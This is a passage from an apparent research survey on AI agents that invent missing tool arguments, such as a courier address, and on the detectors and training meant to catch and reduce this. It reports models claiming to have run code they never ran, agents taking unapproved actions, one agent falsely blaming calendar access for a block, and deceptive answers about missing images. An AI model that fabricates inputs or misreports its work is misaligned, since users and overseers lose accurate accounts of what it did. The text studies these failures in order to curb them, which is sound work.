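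Anthropic has some evidence about what happens inside a model when it fills a gap. It used a method that turns a model's internal activity into a written description, mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one session, the model had no way to run code but told the user that one strategy for a game had won "in my runs". The description at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". If the description is accurate, the model internally represented the result as made up.

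The same investigation also found the opposite pattern. In some sessions, the model took an important action the user had not asked for, while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. An agent in a similar state might enter 22 Station Road as though the user had supplied it. Anthropic drew these cases mainly from sessions already flagged as concerning, so they show that both patterns can occur, but not how often.

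Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the courier request at a time:

| Change | If the agent has missed the gap | If it has noticed but is under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| State plainly that no address is available | It invents far fewer addresses | It still invents many |
| Give full credit for entering "not provided" | Little changes | It invents far fewer addresses |
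| Read its internal activity with and without an address | The activity looks much the same | The activity differs before it fills the field |

Some existing results resemble the first row. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents fabricated answers less than half as often when a tool explicitly refused permission as when it silently returned partial data. Making the problem visible seems to reduce fabrication but not eliminate it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) sets up this comparison more systematically, with 1,024 requests for fictional values such as an account balance or a stock level. Two of its eight types of tool failure signal to the model that something has gone wrong, and the other six do not.

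Yin and colleagues reminded their trained model not to use any tool that it had not been given, but its hallucination rate with no tool fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. This is some evidence against simple inattention, although the reminder stated a rule and didn't point out that the tool was missing. The login tasks are stronger evidence against it, because every model guessed even though a login screen makes the need for a password obvious.

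The second row is hard to test because adding a "not provided" option also reminds the agent that a value might be missing. Researchers would need to vary the reminder and the reward separately. They should also record when an agent first shows signs of noticing the gap. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents recognised a problem only after taking an irreversible step, for example by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

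Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other, sometimes because a value is missing. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The ability to hold back was largely independent of general skill at tasks, so a more capable agent won't necessarily stop when it should. This result is consistent with pressure to finish, but also with noticing a gap being a separate skill.

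On present evidence, both explanations are needed. Pressure to finish, or a habit learned under that pressure, best explains cases where the gap is obvious, such as the login screen. Failure to notice the gap is more plausible when a user writes "my office" in an ordinary sentence and nothing on the screen draws attention to the missing address.

### Which causes also produce false facts?

Required fields explain few ordinary factual errors, because a model answering in free text can always write "I don't know". They matter more when a program requires the fact, such as a founding year for every company profile, and doesn't accept "unknown".

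*AgentAM* shows this contrast within a single system. When the tools were disconnected, conceptual questions led to no fake tool calls, although 8% of the answers got facts about the prediction models wrong. The fake calls appeared when users asked for something only a tool could supply.

Rewards for guessing affect both confabulated inputs and factual hallucination, and training for reasoning may too. Yin and colleagues chose requests that a model could not answer from memory, so their results don't directly concern false facts. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training also made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

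Failing to notice the gap can also contribute to either error, but the same reminder won't necessarily help with both. Telling an agent to check every required field might prevent the invented address but not the wrong year, which comes from a gap in the model's own memory.

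## Can the same detector catch both?

The best-known detector of factual hallucinations puts the same question to a model several times and measures how much the answers differ, without consulting any reference work. This works because a model that is guessing at a fact will often guess differently each time. But an agent guessing at a pickup time may choose the same time on every attempt, in which case the detector treats the guess as reliable.

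Other detectors examine the model's internal activity, the conversation, the tool's specification or outside references. Most catch one error much better than the other.

### When every guess is the same

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the repeated-question method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and simple mathematics. They sample ten answers and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one. If p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, then

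semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full method works out p(c) from the probabilities the model gave to its words. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of the samples in each group.

Suppose a model gives an obscure scientist's birthday ten times, and five samples say 12 March, three say 4 July and two say 30 October. By the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

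−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, about 2.30 nats. The score is a reason not to rely on any of the three dates, although one of them may be right.

Now suppose the courier request arrives ten times without a collection time, and the agent enters 09:00 every time. All ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0, the lowest possible score. The agent fills the field as consistently as if the user had supplied the time. Nine o'clock is an obvious default, but no single address is typical, so invented addresses would probably vary more and semantic entropy might catch some of them.

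The opposite mistake is possible too. If the user writes "any time on Friday will do", ten bookings might have ten different times, all of them acceptable.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. They used the standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, about 0.09 above the next-best method. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because recent models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The results therefore apply to gaps in a model's knowledge, not to information missing from a user's input.

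In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar warned that the method won't catch mistakes a model makes consistently, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Sampled tool calls vary less in meaning than ordinary answers do, which gives semantic entropy less to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on eight fairly small open models. On four sets of requests combined, semantic entropy scored 0.72. A simpler measure, based only on the probability the model gave to the whole call as it wrote it, scored 0.76 from a single sample. The sampled calls fell into 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for a set of ordinary questions. In one example, a model added an unexpected year, 1882, to a call about Auguste Rodin's *The Kiss*. All the samples meant the same thing, so semantic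 entropy gave no sign of the error.

Ye and colleagues counted wrong calls of every kind, so their scores don't show how well either measure detects invented inputs. Disagreement between repeated calls helps catch wrong calls in general. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to compare repeated calls and replace doubtful ones with "I don't know". For a small Llama model on 10,000 varied requests, comparing the text of the calls raised the net score (right minus wrong) from 0.34 to 0.45.

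But the gain almost vanished on requests that no available tool suited. The score rose only from 0.025 to 0.042, though it reached 0.217 when the classifier also used the model's probabilities. These requests are the most similar to one with a missing address, because in both cases the agent shouldn't make the call.

### A detector that names the unsupported value

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested semantic entropy directly on invented inputs. Their software labelled each call by comparing it with the simulated user's hidden record. They cleared wrongly flagged values in two ways, by searching the user's messages for the exact value and by asking a large language model whether the user had implied it. A person then verified the labels on all the test data.

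Their own detector, the Latent Critic, is a small add-on to the agent's model. It processes the same text as the model while the model writes a tool call. When the call is complete, a special marker prompts the add-on for a verdict, which is "ok", "wrong_tool", or "ungrounded" followed by the argument's name, as in "ungrounded: date". The researchers trained the add-on on 16,000 examples and left the agent's model unchanged.

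The add-on was compared with semantic entropy and two other detectors, a linear probe and an external judge. The linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The external judge is a separate model of similar size that reads only the conversation and the call. Both were trained on the same data as the add-on. The table gives AUROC scores for detecting ungrounded arguments with two agent models, on tasks like those in training and on an unfamiliar set.

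| Detector | Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh write that the sampling methods fail to detect ungrounded values at all. This claim is too strong for the similar tasks, where 0.639 is clearly better than chance, but fair for the unfamiliar ones. They attribute the failure to models often making up values confidently, sometimes giving a guess a probability above 80%.

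The judge's score of 0.915 on Qwen3-4B is the more surprising result, because the judge had no access to the agent's internal activity. This suggests that the text of the conversation contains most of the evidence a detector needs. A model with 122 billion parameters helped label the data, but the judge had only 4 billion. A larger judge might have narrowed or closed the gap.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The probe and semantic entropy only had to separate grounded calls from ungrounded ones, while the judge and the add-on were also tested on calls to the wrong tool. The first column rests on only 303 calls. On the second agent model, no detector transferred well to unfamiliar tasks, so a developer who changes both the model and the tools can't assume the detector still works.

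The add-on was the fastest of the three detectors. On the same hardware, it added 58 milliseconds to a call, compared with 884 milliseconds for the judge and more than 12 seconds for ten-sample semantic entropy. But a detector that runs before every call must also raise few false alarms. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh let each detector flag only 1% of good calls, the add-on caught 38.7% of the ungrounded ones, the judge 28.3% and semantic entropy 4.7%. With the limit at 5%, the add-on caught 75.5%.

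The add-on also can't predict when the model will invent something. Its average confidence that something was ungrounded stayed below 20% until the model had written the name of the unsupported field, then jumped to 95%.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the detector block calls in a running agent. One version returned a general error message, and the other named the unsupported argument. These are the results on 500 tasks similar to the training tasks:

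| | Executed values that were correct | Required values supplied | Tasks completed | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 49.7% | 54.8% | 16.4% | None |
| Block with a general message | 66.1% | 41.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| Block and name the argument | 69.8% | 54.4% | 22.1% | 2.9% |

Both versions used the same detector to block, so the difference between them comes from the message. The agent recovered in 37.0% of the runs with a block when the message named the argument, compared with 23.9% when it didn't. An agent told only that something was wrong often changed the wrong value or guessed again.

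Most blocked runs still failed. In one, the user asked for a meeting with Sarah, and the agent made up a date, a time and a duration of 30 minutes. After the detector blocked the call, the agent asked the user for the day and time but entered 30 minutes again. The detector blocked that call too, and the agent responded by falsely telling the user that it was having trouble accessing the calendar system, when the actual obstacle was the missing duration.

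On 200 unfamiliar tasks, agents completed only about 2% with or without the detector. The detector also blocked 13.2% of good calls on these tasks, even when it named the argument. Only 27% of the failed runs contained an ungrounded argument or a wrong tool, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented most of the failures.

### Tracing each value to a source

A provenance check identifies where each argument came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, treats provenance as especially important because a legitimate tool becomes unsafe when an agent gives it values from an unreliable source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the sources of every argument and whether the agent copied the value, derived it from something else, or generated it.

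For a courier booked on Saturday 5 December 2026, with no office address on file, such a check might produce this record:

| Argument | Value entered | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2026-12-11 | "Friday" in the user's message, and today's date | Derived |
| Service | Standard | The default in the tool's description | Copied |
| Address | 22 Station Road | None | Generated |
| Time | 10:00 | None | Generated |

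The last two rows are the invented inputs. The check would find them just as easily if the agent had entered the same values a hundred times. But it needs a reliable record of where each value came from, because an agent that reports its own sources may invent a source as readily as an address.

The simplest way to automate the check is to search the conversation for each value, but this works poorly. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's data on similar tasks, 73.2% of grounded values appeared in the conversation nearly word for word, but so did 51.1% of the invented ones. Agents often assembled a made-up value from unrelated parts of the conversation. Plain word matching scored 0.670 on these tasks, slightly better than semantic entropy and far below the trained detectors.

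If the user had mentioned a dentist's appointment at 22 Station Road earlier in the conversation, a text search would accept the address for the courier, even though the user never connected it with the office. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh cleared flagged values this way when labelling their data, so some invented values probably entered their training data as grounded. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter method, which lists the facts needed to derive a value and looks for evidence of each one. For the courier, the evidence must show both that the user wants a collection from the office and that the office is at 22 Station Road, and the dentist's appointment supports neither.

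Inference causes the opposite problem, because a correctly inferred value may appear nowhere in the text. Checkers differ on whether to allow such values. In *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of agents in conversation, the judge's instructions require the conversation to mention every value explicitly, so an airport code counts as hallucinated if the text doesn't contain it. A strict reading of this rule would even reject 2026-12-11, which merely puts "Friday" into the format the tool requires. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh accept anything the user implied. The same agent could have a much higher rate of invented inputs under *CONFETTI*'s rule than under theirs.

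A field can also be partly grounded. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that when a user gave a time such as "2 PM" and the tool needed a full date and time, the agent used the time and made up the date, and their detector sometimes missed this. In the courier request, if the form has one field for date and time, "Friday" supports the date but nothing supports the time, so a checker has to judge the two parts separately.

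Free text needs even more splitting. The agent might write "Parcel is at reception, please ring the bell" in the courier form's box for notes to the driver. The details about the reception desk and the bell need a source, but the polite wording doesn't. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that give emotional support, has a checker that breaks a reply into small factual units and compares each with the user's statements and the tools' results. It accepts reasonable generalisations and ignores purely supportive remarks. Deciding which generalisations are reasonable again takes judgement, so part of the provenance check depends on another language model's opinion.

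### What a well-formed call can hide

Checks against a tool's specification are quicker and more certain, but narrower in scope. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that rejects a call if the tool doesn't exist, a required field is missing, the call contains a field the tool doesn't have, or a value has the wrong type (such as "all of it" for a payment amount) or falls outside the permitted range.

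Iyer counted 322 bad calls from ten models given prompts designed to provoke them. The check rejects all 322, but this follows from how Iyer defined a bad call. One error, naming a non-existent tool, occurred 34 times when models wrote their calls as free text and 3 times when they used an interface that enforces the specification.

The check is designed to accept every well-formed call to a real tool. Iyer acknowledges that it therefore misses some calls in which an agent gives one tool values meant for another, because the values happen to fit. In a scripted test, 61 of 400 calls with values meant for another tool passed. An invented address passes for the same reason, but Iyer's five categories don't include this error, so the count of 322 excludes it.

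Stricter rules help only a little. The check in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) also enforces length limits and email address format, but a made-up email address can easily have the right format. *Gecko* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each value makes sense, for instance whether an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. This model receives the call and the specification but not the conversation, and it is instructed to accept a value when in doubt. An invented collection time of ten o'clock passes because it is plausible. AgentToolkit's *SPARC* combines a structural check with an analysis of the call's meaning, but such an analysis can catch an invented address only if it includes the conversation.

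Software can sometimes check a value against the agent's working environment. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents that write code. Before a command runs, the detector checks whether the files and program modules named in it exist. On 2,508 actions, it caught 72.2% of the bad ones, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. The strongest of three language-model judges caught 53.5%, and 69.4% of its warnings were correct. That judge took about 18 seconds for a typical action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the detector.

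Those results apply to values that cause an error. Shan and colleagues found bad actions by searching failed runs for error messages, so an invented path that led to a real but irrelevant file would not have been in the test. The detector would pass such a path anyway, because the file exists. Similarly, a map search would not flag the courier's 22 Station Road, because the address exists.

### Looking the answer up

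A retrieval-based fact-checker searches for relevant documents or records. It looks up the courier company in a register, finds 1994, and flags the model's answer of 1987. It can catch a mistake that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't.

*KG-Guard* (2026) compares the two approaches on questions about public facts. Its detector checks answers using facts retrieved from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It outscored a method based on ten repeated samples in five of six combinations of model and question set, sometimes by a wide margin (74.6 against 34.4, on a scale to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms). The sampling method scored slightly higher in the sixth. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, recommends combining several safeguards. Semantic entropy can flag doubtful answers, and retrieval can restrict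 a model to approved sources and let it decline when they contain nothing relevant.

Retrieval helps with an invented input only when a record of the right value exists. If the user's contacts list the office at 40 Mill Lane, a search finds it and shows that 22 Station Road is wrong. The pickup time may have no such record. A search could establish that the firm collects between 09:00 and 17:00, which makes 10:00 possible but doesn't show that the user wants it. A fact-checker that accepted this as confirmation would wrongly support an invented value.

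### Can one check cover facts and inputs?

A provenance check can cover both errors if the agent has to look up every fact it states. *AgentLTL* (2026) requires every entity in an agent's final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. If that rule included dates, it would apply to the founding year as well as the pickup address, and 1987 would fail because no tool had returned it.

The correct year would also fail if the model recalled it from memory, so the rule works by forbidding the agent to rely on its own knowledge. The rule also accepts any error in the source. And it has a loophole for bookings, because many tools return a confirmation that repeats the details they were given. Once the courier tool has returned "collection from 22 Station Road", the invented address appears in a tool result, and the agent can repeat it to the user or copy it into another form without breaking the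 rule. To catch this, a checker would have to trace the address back past the confirmation to the agent's own call.

A single detector trained on examples of false text is unlikely to catch both problems well. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, tested detectors on answers that models write after a tool has returned its results. Detectors trained on hallucinations from settings without tools did poorly, and training on tool-based examples made up much of the difference. Those two settings are more alike than a wrong founding year and an invented address, because both involve comparing an answer with a source. Trained detectors can also learn to rely on irrelevant wording. In one category of the early *ToolHACE* data, 99% of the bad answers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", and the researchers had to rewrite them so that a detector couldn't rely on the phrase.

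The methods compare as follows for the two errors:

| Method | Wrong founding year | Invented address or time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Catches it when the model's guesses vary | Misses it when the guesses agree | Takes consistency for knowledge |
| Trained add-on or judge (Latent Critic study) | Not tested | Catches most on familiar tasks | Can weaken with a new model or new tools |
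| Provenance check | Flags any year recalled from memory, right or wrong | Catches it when no source exists | Accidental matches, inferred values and free text |
| Specification check | Misses it | Misses it if well-formed | Examines only the form of a value |
| Check of files and modules | Does not apply | Catches files that don't exist | Accepts anything that exists |
| Retrieval | Catches it when a good source covers the company | Catches it only if the user's records hold the right value | Cannot confirm an unrecorded choice |

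Some errors need two of these methods. When an agent enters a company's old head-office address from memory, a provenance check flags it because it has no source in the conversation or the records. Retrieval then supplies the current address. When the same check flags the pickup time, there may be nothing to retrieve, and only the user can supply it.

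## Do the same remedies work for both?

Which remedy works depends mostly on whether the missing information is public, like a courier company's founding year, or private, like the user's office address. A detector can block a courier booking that has an unsupported address, but the agent still needs the right address to make the booking.

| What changes | Remedy | Wrong founding year | Invented address or time |
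|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can draw on | More training text, web search | Helps | Helps only if the value is public |
| | The user's contacts, calendar and past bookings | Rarely helps | Helps if the value is there |
| What the form accepts | A fixed list of values | Rarely helps | Helps if the list has the right value |
| | A blank, or "not provided" | Helps when a program demands the fact | Helps |
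| What the agent does before acting | Asking the user | Rarely helps, as the user doesn't know either | Helps |
| | Disclosing a guess | Helps a reader who checks | Helps while the user can still object |
| What training rewards | Credit for admitting a gap | Helps, but unevenly | Helps |
| What the prompt forbids | "Never invent missing arguments" | Does not apply | Weak on its own |

### More knowledge and better records

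On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, GPT-5 got 0.8% of its claims about people and places wrong with web search and 1.4% without it. OpenAI's earlier o3 model got 5.1% wrong with search and 7.9% without. These figures come from a *Nature* article quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a post on the website Human Progress. Search cut GPT-5's error rate by about two-fifths and o3's by about a third. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5 without search did far better than o3 with it. Without search, the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step, did better than both, with 1.1% wrong.

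References are harder. Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but it still got 39% of them wrong.

A web search doesn't help with the courier booking and could do harm. If the agent looks up the user's employer and finds a head office in another city, it will have a source for an address the user never meant.

An agent can search the user's contacts, calendar and past bookings for private information, just as it would search the web for public facts. It should do this before asking the user, because searching takes none of the user's time, although the records may be out of date.

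### Replacing free text with a list

The factory agent that searched for "BOND-1" had a tool that accepted any text as a station's identifier. Chethan tested a tool that accepts only real identifiers. The experiment used simulated plants in six industries, with 12 everyday questions for each, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?" The model, Qwen3-32B, had to turn the station's ordinary name into an identifier. It answered all 72 questions twice, once with free text and once with a list of valid identifiers and some background on each.

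With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), including "TABLET-PRESS-1" and "CNC-BAY-A". With the list, it invented none, and all 72 queries returned the right result.

The zero follows from the design, because the tool no longer allowed any other result. The model also picked the right entry every time, which is more informative. The free-text figures are less clear, because Chethan counts 27 queries with empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers in the table but includes them in the 31 in the text. The text also lists only 14 identifiers that matched the database, which would leave 58 that did not. The true rate of invention may therefore be well above 43%.

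Chethan acknowledges that the comparison used the weakest possible baseline, and that a list alone, without the background information, would probably have prevented most of the inventions. The experiment also didn't test simpler help, such as showing the model a few valid identifiers.

Each question in this experiment named the thing it was about, so the model lacked only the identifier. If a user had asked about "the station" without naming one, a model given a list of six could have picked S4. That choice would have been just as invented as BOND-1 but much harder to spot. A list therefore needs an entry for "not specified", like the one in Tzanis and Klontzas's multiple-choice agents. A courier tool could offer the user's saved addresses and "not provided". If the user has two offices, the agent can still pick the wrong one, but it can no longer send the driver to an address the user never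 saved.

Lists do little for the founding year, because any sensible list of years includes both 1987 and 1994.

Leaving a field blank works for more kinds of value, provided the form allows it. An empty box for notes to the driver does no harm. An empty address box stops the collection, but the dispatcher can see that the address is missing and ring the user, whereas an invented address such as "22 Station Road" would give the dispatcher no reason to call. Similarly, if a database of company profiles lists a founding year as "unknown", somebody can see that it is missing and fill it in later.

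### When is a question worth asking?

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be right, how much a mistake would cost, and how much trouble the question is. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, L the cost of a mistake and q the cost of a question. A guess then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, so the agent should ask if

(1 − p) × L > q, which means p < 1 − q/L

Suppose a wrong delivery costs 40 and a question costs 1, in whatever unit the user prefers.

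| Chance that the guess is right | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| 97.5% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 99% | 0.4 | 1 | Proceed and disclose the assumption |

A guess that is 90% likely to be right has four times the expected loss of asking a question. This calculation is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The loss from asking is 1 more than from a correct guess, and the loss from a wrong guess is 39 more than from asking, so the confidence threshold for guessing is the same as on a test that deducts 39 points for a wrong answer.

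Under the rule, an agent would seldom use a value that has no source. An address made up from nothing is almost certainly wrong, so its expected loss is close to 40. A choice between two offices in the user's contacts might be right half the time, for an expected loss of 20. To have a 99% chance of being right, the agent would normally need real evidence, such as a long series of past collections from the same office.

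Disclosing an assumption lowers the expected loss of guessing if the user can still correct it. Suppose the agent shows the user a draft booking, and the user would catch three-quarters of the mistakes. A guess that is 90% likely to be right then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.25 × 40 = 1, the same as asking a question. Once the driver has left, the user can't catch a mistake in time, and the expected loss is back to 4.

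The agent also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of p. If it believes a guess is 99% likely to be right when such guesses are right only 90% of the time, it will proceed when it should have asked. When the stakes are high, the estimate can be somewhat wrong without changing the decision. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that models sometimes give a made-up value a probability above 80%, but at 80% the expected loss is 8, so the agent should still ask under the rule.

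A question is worthless if no answer to it would change what the agent does. If the courier collects from a staffed reception desk at any hour for the same price, the agent needn't ask about the time. Decision theorists call the worth of an answer the value of information, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to assistants. The paper's prompt for an agent that answers factual questions encourages it to commit to an answer sooner, because the user will correct an off-topic answer and the agent can try again. That makes sense in a chat, where the user loses a few seconds to a wrong answer, but it would be bad advice for an agent that sends drivers.

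When an agent is missing a fact, the same calculation applies to searching instead of asking the user. A user who asks for a company's founding year can't supply it, although they can explain which of two similarly named companies they meant.

### Do agents ask the right questions?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a request and a set of records, while an operator knows facts that are missing from the records or wrong in them. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00, and the agent can find this out only by asking the operator.

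Optimisation software identifies which hidden facts change the best plan. The researchers paired many of these facts with a lookalike that doesn't change it. In the same task, the lookalike is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but leaves the best plan the same. An agent that asks about everything should find both kinds of fact equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should mostly find the facts that change the plan.

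The researchers told the agents to ask before submitting a plan, explaining that the operator would carry out the first one submitted. They scored each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible to carry out).

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Average score, facts hidden | Average score, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
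| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible. So for the most part, they could plan well enough but didn't find out what they needed.

The three models that asked questions regularly aimed them poorly. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and only slightly fewer of the lookalikes (32% to 41%). On a set of 17 larger problems, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those problems and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

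After the operator rejected a plan, the agents could revise it up to twice, and their average scores improved to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it had asked almost no questions, because it could tell from the rejection that something was wrong. A courier company would accept the mistaken booking without any warning, and the user would learn of the mistake when nobody collected the parcel.

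Ask2Decide is better evidence that agents ask poor questions than that they invent inputs. An agent that plans around 11:40 has copied an outdated value from its records, not made one up, and 48% of the hidden facts are changes to a number like this. The test is also stricter than most workplaces. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so it would not answer "Any other constraints?", whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the early return. Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, and each model attempted each task once.

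The courier request is easier in one respect, because the agent can see what to ask about from the tool's list of required fields. It would be more like Ask2Decide if the user's contacts listed an address that the firm had left last month.

### Training that rewards an admitted gap

Xu and colleagues, who classified tool hallucinations, also developed a training method called reliability alignment. It adds two actions, changing tools and talking to the user, because a model that can only make tool calls has no good option when a required value is missing.

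The first training stage uses 10,000 example tasks, of which 4,000 are ordinary, 3,000 come with unsuitable tools and 3,000 lack a value. Worked examples teach the model to change tools when they are unsuitable and to ask the user when a value is missing. In the second stage, the model produces ten attempts at a time, and GPT-4o sorts them. Further training then teaches the model to rank a correct call first, asking or changing tools next, and a hallucinated call last.

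| Model | Hallucinated tool calls, before and after | Tasks passed without relying on them, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% → 14.6% | 65.3% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% → 17.6% | 65.1% → 73.0% |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% → 18.3% | 62.5% → 69.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which on their own cut the Llama model's rate to 23.4%. Preference training alone cut it only to 46.1%. StepTool, an earlier method that rewards progress at each step of a task, left the rate at 52.9%, slightly worse than before, so training a model to succeed evidently doesn't teach it when to stop. Xu and colleagues also found that increasing the amount of ordinary training data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples didn't reduce hallucination.

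The results probably overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4o both sorted the training attempts and judged the final ones, and the researchers created the gaps in the test tasks in much the same way as those in the training tasks. On APIBench, an outside set of tasks, the hallucination rate fell less, for example from 10.5% to 5.5%. The rates also cover every kind of tool hallucination. The experiment included no closed-book questions, so it doesn't show whether a model that learns to ask for an address also becomes more careful about founding years.

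OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and found that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI changed the training by giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed important content from the user's request.

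The card has results for both kinds of error. These are the figures for the versions that reason before answering:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool, deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible programming task, deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, unanswerable questions recognised | 44% | 53% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers to factual questions | 46% | 40% |

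GPT-5 is much better than o3 at reporting a missing input, but only a little better at abstaining when it lacks a fact. On SimpleQA, o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, which means it still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about 89% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

This is not inevitable. Among the smaller reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a wrong answer to about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, while GPT-5's small version did so for only about 33%. The GPT-5 model's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%. A model can therefore learn to admit gaps in its knowledge too, but getting better at handling missing inputs doesn't guarantee that it will.

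These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reward. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, and OpenAI separately trained it to browse better and to make fewer factual errors from memory. On typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing available, its share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. Closed-book questions are a hard test of that training, and longer answers improved more.

The progress on missing images didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, tried to answer more of the missing-image questions than GPT-5.1 did. When the instructions were strict, such as "Only output an integer", the share rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. With looser instructions it rose from 34.1% to 54%. These figures may not be comparable with the earlier 9%, because OpenAI had by then split the questions by how strictly they prescribed the form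 of the answer.

OpenAI concluded that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. An instruction to output only an integer works like a required field, since it gives the model no way to report that the image is missing. The rise under looser instructions suggests that the format was only part of the problem. Over the same period, the model's factual accuracy on typical prompts stayed level or improved slightly, and the overall rate of deception that OpenAI measured in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A developer watching only those two measures would have missed the model's decline on prompts with missing images.

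### Is it enough to forbid invention?

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "never invent missing arguments". The available evidence suggests this isn't enough. Yin and colleagues' reminder not to use unavailable tools barely lowered their trained model's hallucination rate, though that experiment withheld tools rather than argument values.

The prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* forbids invented values. The 12 models tested completed between 21% and 51% of the tasks. All of them did worst when a fault between the agent and the tool dropped or altered the values in a call, completing 13% to 35% of those tasks. Agents given the instruction still often fail when values go missing, but the study does not test the instruction directly, because the researchers caused the faults themselves and did not run the tasks without the instruction.

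Ask2Decide also suggests that the same instruction affects agents differently. All four agents were advised to ask before planning, yet one averaged 8.2 questions and another 0.6, with none on the medium and hard tasks. One instruction can also override another, as happened when GPT-5.2 was told to give an integer. OpenAI has observed, in connection with excessive flattery, that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

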